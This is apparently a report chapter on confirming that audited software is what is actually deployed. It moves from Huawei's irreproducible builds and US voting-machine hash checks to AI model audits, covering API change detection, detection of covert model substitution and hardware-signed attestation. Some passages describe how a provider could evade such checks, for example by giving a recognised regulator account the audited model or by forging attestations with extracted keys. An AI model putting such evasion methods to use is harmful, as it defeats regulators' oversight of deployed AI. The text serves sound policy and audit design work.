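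In 2018, with 38 staff, the centre completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to the network operators, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). But the plan had always been to confirm that the source code the staff examined was the code running in British networks. In March 2019, more than eight years after the centre opened, the board reported that nobody could be confident of this. The board's earlier reports had also warned that Huawei could not get a consistent result when it built the same product repeatedly, according to Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware*.

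Huawei had supplied four products for a trial. The centre managed a repeatable build of one, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions their networks didn't have. The centre had not finished checking the other three.

The centre traced the failure to the way Huawei built its software. The company kept poor records of which code, tools and scripts went into each product. Some of its tools were so old that their makers no longer supported them, and some could produce different results from the same input. Many of the virtual machines Huawei used to compile its products still contained files from earlier work, and the centre could not easily recreate those machines.

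The NCSC did not believe the Chinese state had caused these defects. They were still serious, because in such a disorderly process a deliberate change would have been hard to tell from an accidental one. *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, called it unfair to single out Huawei, since other makers of operating systems and firmware seldom achieved reproducible builds either. That is a reasonable defence of Huawei's engineers, but it did not make the operators any more certain of what they had installed.

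The NCSC and the centre decided that Huawei should redesign its build process instead of trying to match products one at a time. During 2020 Huawei supplied eight builds that the centre could link to source code, and promised to do the same for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). The Oversight Board saw no overall improvement in the quality of the software that year. A reproducible build only proves that examiners are reading the code in use, which may still be of poor quality.

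By then the policy had changed. In July 2020, after the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei, the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because it might no longer be able to assess them well enough.

The British government should have required a working build process before the centre began its reviews, since Huawei had little reason to hurry once its equipment was in the networks. AI examiners have an easier task because they test the weights themselves. They only have to confirm that the weights they tested are the ones in use, without repeating the training to check that it produces the same model.

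### Hash checks on voting machines

American voting authorities avoid Huawei's problem by not letting the manufacturer compile the approved version. Instead, a laboratory accredited by the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) compiles the manufacturer's source code into what the EAC calls a trusted build. The laboratory then calculates reference hashes, which officials can compare with hashes of the software on their machines. According to NIST, the US standards agency, federal guidance also requires the repository that holds the reference information to keep the original storage media, in a form nobody can alter, until the EAC allows it to archive them.

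Since a 2021 change in the law, Texas has required a hash check on a sample of machines before every election. For each type of machine, a county must check ten or 5% of them, whichever is fewer, so a county with 60 ballot-marking machines checks three. If one of the 60 has been altered, a random sample of three has a 5% chance of including it. If ten have been altered, the chance of including at least one is about 43%. The rule is adequate for finding a wrong version installed across the county, but weak against an attacker who needs to alter only a few machines.

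Checks are less common elsewhere. Zero Day reports that most jurisdictions don't check hashes before and after each election. The EAC handled 54 requests for hash validation in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). In the 2025 fiscal year it handled 48, from 30 counties and two townships, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The United States has more than 3,000 counties. Some counties get their reference hashes from the state, so the true number of checks is higher, but the federal programme is voluntary and small.

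In September 2025, EAC staff watched officials in Cochise County, Arizona, check 35 machines and computers, and every hash matched, according to the EAC's *Cochise County Elections Department, AZ Hash Verification Project Report* (2026). The EAC has also found certified software on every system in its field reviews. However, these places invited the reviewers, and a county that suspected a problem might not have done so.

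The best-known failure was in the checking tool. In 2020 Brian Mechler, who was testing ES&S voting software for Texas, forgot to load the reference hash. The company's program reported a match even though it had compared nothing. Federal testing had missed the fault. Appel and Greenhalgh, in *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing*, add that ES&S told its technicians to take their reference hashes from the first installation. If that installation had the wrong software, every later check would have approved the same software.

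Texas also learned that some real checks had failed and that ES&S had told counties to ignore the result. The company blamed a small image file containing a copyright date, and said a mismatch caused only by this file was "considered a match". The testing laboratories agreed the file was harmless, and officials allowed the software with the presidential election weeks away. ES&S was probably right about the cause, but a county could not tell a file with an old copyright date from a malicious file in the same place, and an insider would have known which file to alter.

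In *Hash Validation Procedures for Logic and Accuracy Testing* (2022), Keith Ingram, Texas's director of elections, told counties not to use a manufacturer's tool to compare hashes. But counties still rely on the manufacturer's instructions to produce the hash from the machine. Andrew Appel, the Princeton computer scientist who had studied New Jersey's machines, examined this weakness for Texas in *Examination Report on the Hart Verity Vanguard 1.0 Voting System* (2025). When a machine calculates its own hash, the check can catch a wrong version installed by mistake, but an attacker who controls the machine can make it report the hash that officials expect.

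Officials can get better evidence by removing the memory card and hashing its contents on another computer. This would still miss an attack on the low-level software stored on the circuit board. Appel's final safeguard is to count a random sample of paper ballots by hand, which works whatever software the machine is running. A regulator can do something similar for an AI model by examining a sample of the answers that real users received.

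### What can change while a model keeps its name

An AI service has more parts than a voting machine, and the provider can change any of them without renaming the model:

- the weights, by training the model further;
- the compression of the weights, by storing each number less precisely so that the model is cheaper to run;
- the system instructions, which are text that the model receives before the user's first message;
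- the safety filters on questions and answers;
- the tools the model can use, such as web search or a program that runs code;
- the routing, which decides which of several models answers a question.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that providers update weights, safety policies and the systems that run the model while customers keep using the same address. A customer's product may then start refusing requests it used to handle. Changing the system instructions alone can also cause problems. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates put altered system instructions into use in xAI's chatbot Grok. A hash of Grok's weights would not have detected these changes, because it does not cover the instructions.

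### Detecting a change from outside

Researchers have found cheap ways to detect that a service has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes one. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers asked 189 services for a single word and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible words. They found 37 suspected changes, at 29 of the services. When they asked some of the providers about earlier changes, two replied that they could not share details. One of them, Nebius AI, added that it made changes regularly.

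That method works only if a service reveals its probabilities, and many don't. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes one that needs only the answers. It looks for prompts on which the model is nearly undecided between two answers. If a model answers such a prompt "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, a tiny change in the weights might shift the split to 80% and 20%, which an examiner can detect by repeating the prompt a few dozen times. The researchers used the method on 131 services and reported that it cost a thirtieth as much as the alternatives.

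These methods can give a regulator reason to ask what happened, but they can't show whether the model has become more dangerous. A harmless change to the provider's computers might also set off an alarm.

Checking whether a service runs the model it advertises is harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that a dishonest provider can save money by substituting a smaller model from the same family. A useful test has to detect this without flagging honest providers, and has to keep working when a provider tries to evade it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow" services, which resell access to well-known models, and found patterns of substitution. To estimate their methods' error rates, the researchers built six services, three honest and three that secretly used another model.

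Partial substitution is the hardest kind to catch. If a provider sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model, an examiner who collects 200 answers gets only about 20 from the substitute. Answers also vary between honest services, because they use different instructions and settings for how randomly the model picks words. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), tests that allow for those differences couldn't detect 10% substitution with 200 requests.

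*API-TAIL* scores each answer by how unlikely the advertised model would have been to write it. An unusual setting shifts the scores of all the answers together, while a substitute model leaves individual answers that still look out of place. The researchers tested this on 143,955 responses, including some from 26 honest services running two models with public weights. The examiner needs the advertised model to calculate the scores, so an outsider can't check a secret model this way. A regulator could have the provider score the answers with the audited weights, under the control of an independent agent.

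*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that tests that rely only on the style or content of answers are easier to evade. Whatever test a regulator uses, the regulator should send the questions from ordinary customer accounts, because a provider that recognises the regulator's account could give it the audited model and everyone else a different one.

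### Hardware-signed proof

A regulator would have stronger evidence if the computer could prove which model it was running. Some voting machines already do a simple version of this. *Signed Hash Validation* describes how VotingWorks' machines use a key held in a security chip to sign their software hash and the current time, then display the result as a code that officials can scan. Including the time makes it harder to reuse an old result. However, officials check the code on a VotingWorks website, so they still depend on the manufacturer.

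The sealed hardware that can keep weights from leaking during an audit can also produce this kind of proof. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* explains, the processor calculates a hash of the code and data it has loaded and signs a report with its own key, which anyone can trace to the chip's manufacturer. The examiner then compares the hash with a list of approved versions. If the list is out of date, a version the regulator has since rejected could still pass.

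*Attestable Audits* uses such hardware to certify test results. It suggests that the operator of a self-driving car could use the method after an accident to prove that the car was running the audited model. For this to work, the car's hardware would have to record the model's hash in everyday use, because the audit certificate alone doesn't show which model the operator installed afterwards.

Speed is a problem for that kind of continuous proof. The prototype ran on ordinary processors and was very slow. The researchers estimate that suitable AI chips could reduce the extra time to about five times that of a normal run. A regulator could accept this delay for an audit that lasts a few days, but no provider would want it on every customer's question.

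The proof also depends on trusting the company behind the hardware, in this case Amazon's cloud business. The audit could run on several companies' hardware, so that each party could rely on the one it trusted, but then a flaw in any one company's hardware could leak the model or the test questions. In 2025, researchers extracted keys from Intel's and AMD's hardware, and a provider with such a key might be able to forge certificates for its own machines. For now, a signed certificate is good evidence that a provider has not made a mistake, but weaker evidence that it has not deliberately cheated.

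### Which changes need a new audit

The EAC has a separate procedure for minor changes to voting systems. A laboratory must review the change and agree that it doesn't materially affect how the system works, and the EAC must approve it. In July 2025, the EAC approved a new part for a ballot-box lock this way. States can be stricter: the Texas Secretary of State put one ES&S change through the examination normally reserved for whole new versions, and an examiner who agreed with that decision stressed the importance of hash checks.

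A regulator could adapt this approach to AI. Suppose it audits a model in January, and the provider then makes one change a month.

| Month | What the provider changes | What the regulator should require |
|---|---|---|
| February | It moves the model to new servers | No new audit, if a short fixed test gives matching results |
| March | It compresses the weights to half their size | A partial audit that repeats the main tests of safety and dangerous abilities |
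| April | It rewrites the system instructions and loosens the filter on chemistry questions | A partial audit of the complete product, mostly on chemistry |
| May | It lets the model browse the web and run code | A partial audit of what the model does with those tools, including hacking |
| June | It trains the model further | A full audit |
| July | It sends easy questions to a smaller model | A full audit of the smaller model, and tests of the routing |

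The regulator should use the results of a partial audit to decide whether to require a full one. Suppose the January model refused 970 of 1,000 dangerous requests and the compressed model refuses 940. Failures have doubled from 30 to 60. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large, so the regulator should require a full audit.

The March results for the model alone still hold in April, because the weights haven't changed. The results for the complete product no longer hold, because the filter was part of what the examiners tested. In July, the examiners need to find out whether someone can word a dangerous question so that it looks easy and reaches the weaker model.

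June is the difficult case. A few harmful examples can remove most of a model's safeguards, so the amount of training is a poor guide to its effect, and small amounts should not be exempt. But if the provider trains the model every month and a full audit takes seven weeks, as California's voting-machine review did, each audit will finish after the next version has come out. The regulator could require a partial audit before each release and a full audit of every third version. Some versions would be examined less thoroughly, but the alternative is to stop most updates, including those that fix safety problems. Urgent fixes should be released at once and partially audited within days.

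The provider shouldn't be the only one to decide which changes are minor, as ES&S was with its image file. It can propose a category and give its reasons, but an examiner should confirm the category. The regulator should also require a full audit at least once a year, because a dozen minor changes can add up to a very different product.

To make this possible, the provider would have to keep a record of each change, rather like the change logs in the CFTC's abandoned trading rule. The record should contain:

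- hashes of the weights, system instructions, filter settings, routing rules and list of tools;
- the exact times at which the version was in use, and the share of users who received it;
- the reason for the change, and the name of the person who approved it;
- test results from before and after.

The provider should send the hashes to the regulator on the day of the change, so it can't rewrite the record after an accident. It should also label each stored answer with the version that produced it. Otherwise, an examiner investigating a harmful answer won't know which version to test.

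Hashes are useless for retesting an old model if the provider has deleted the weights. Saving a one-terabyte model every month for five years would take 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. Each copy gives thieves another target, so the provider should encrypt the old versions and keep them offline, with the independent agent holding one of the keys.
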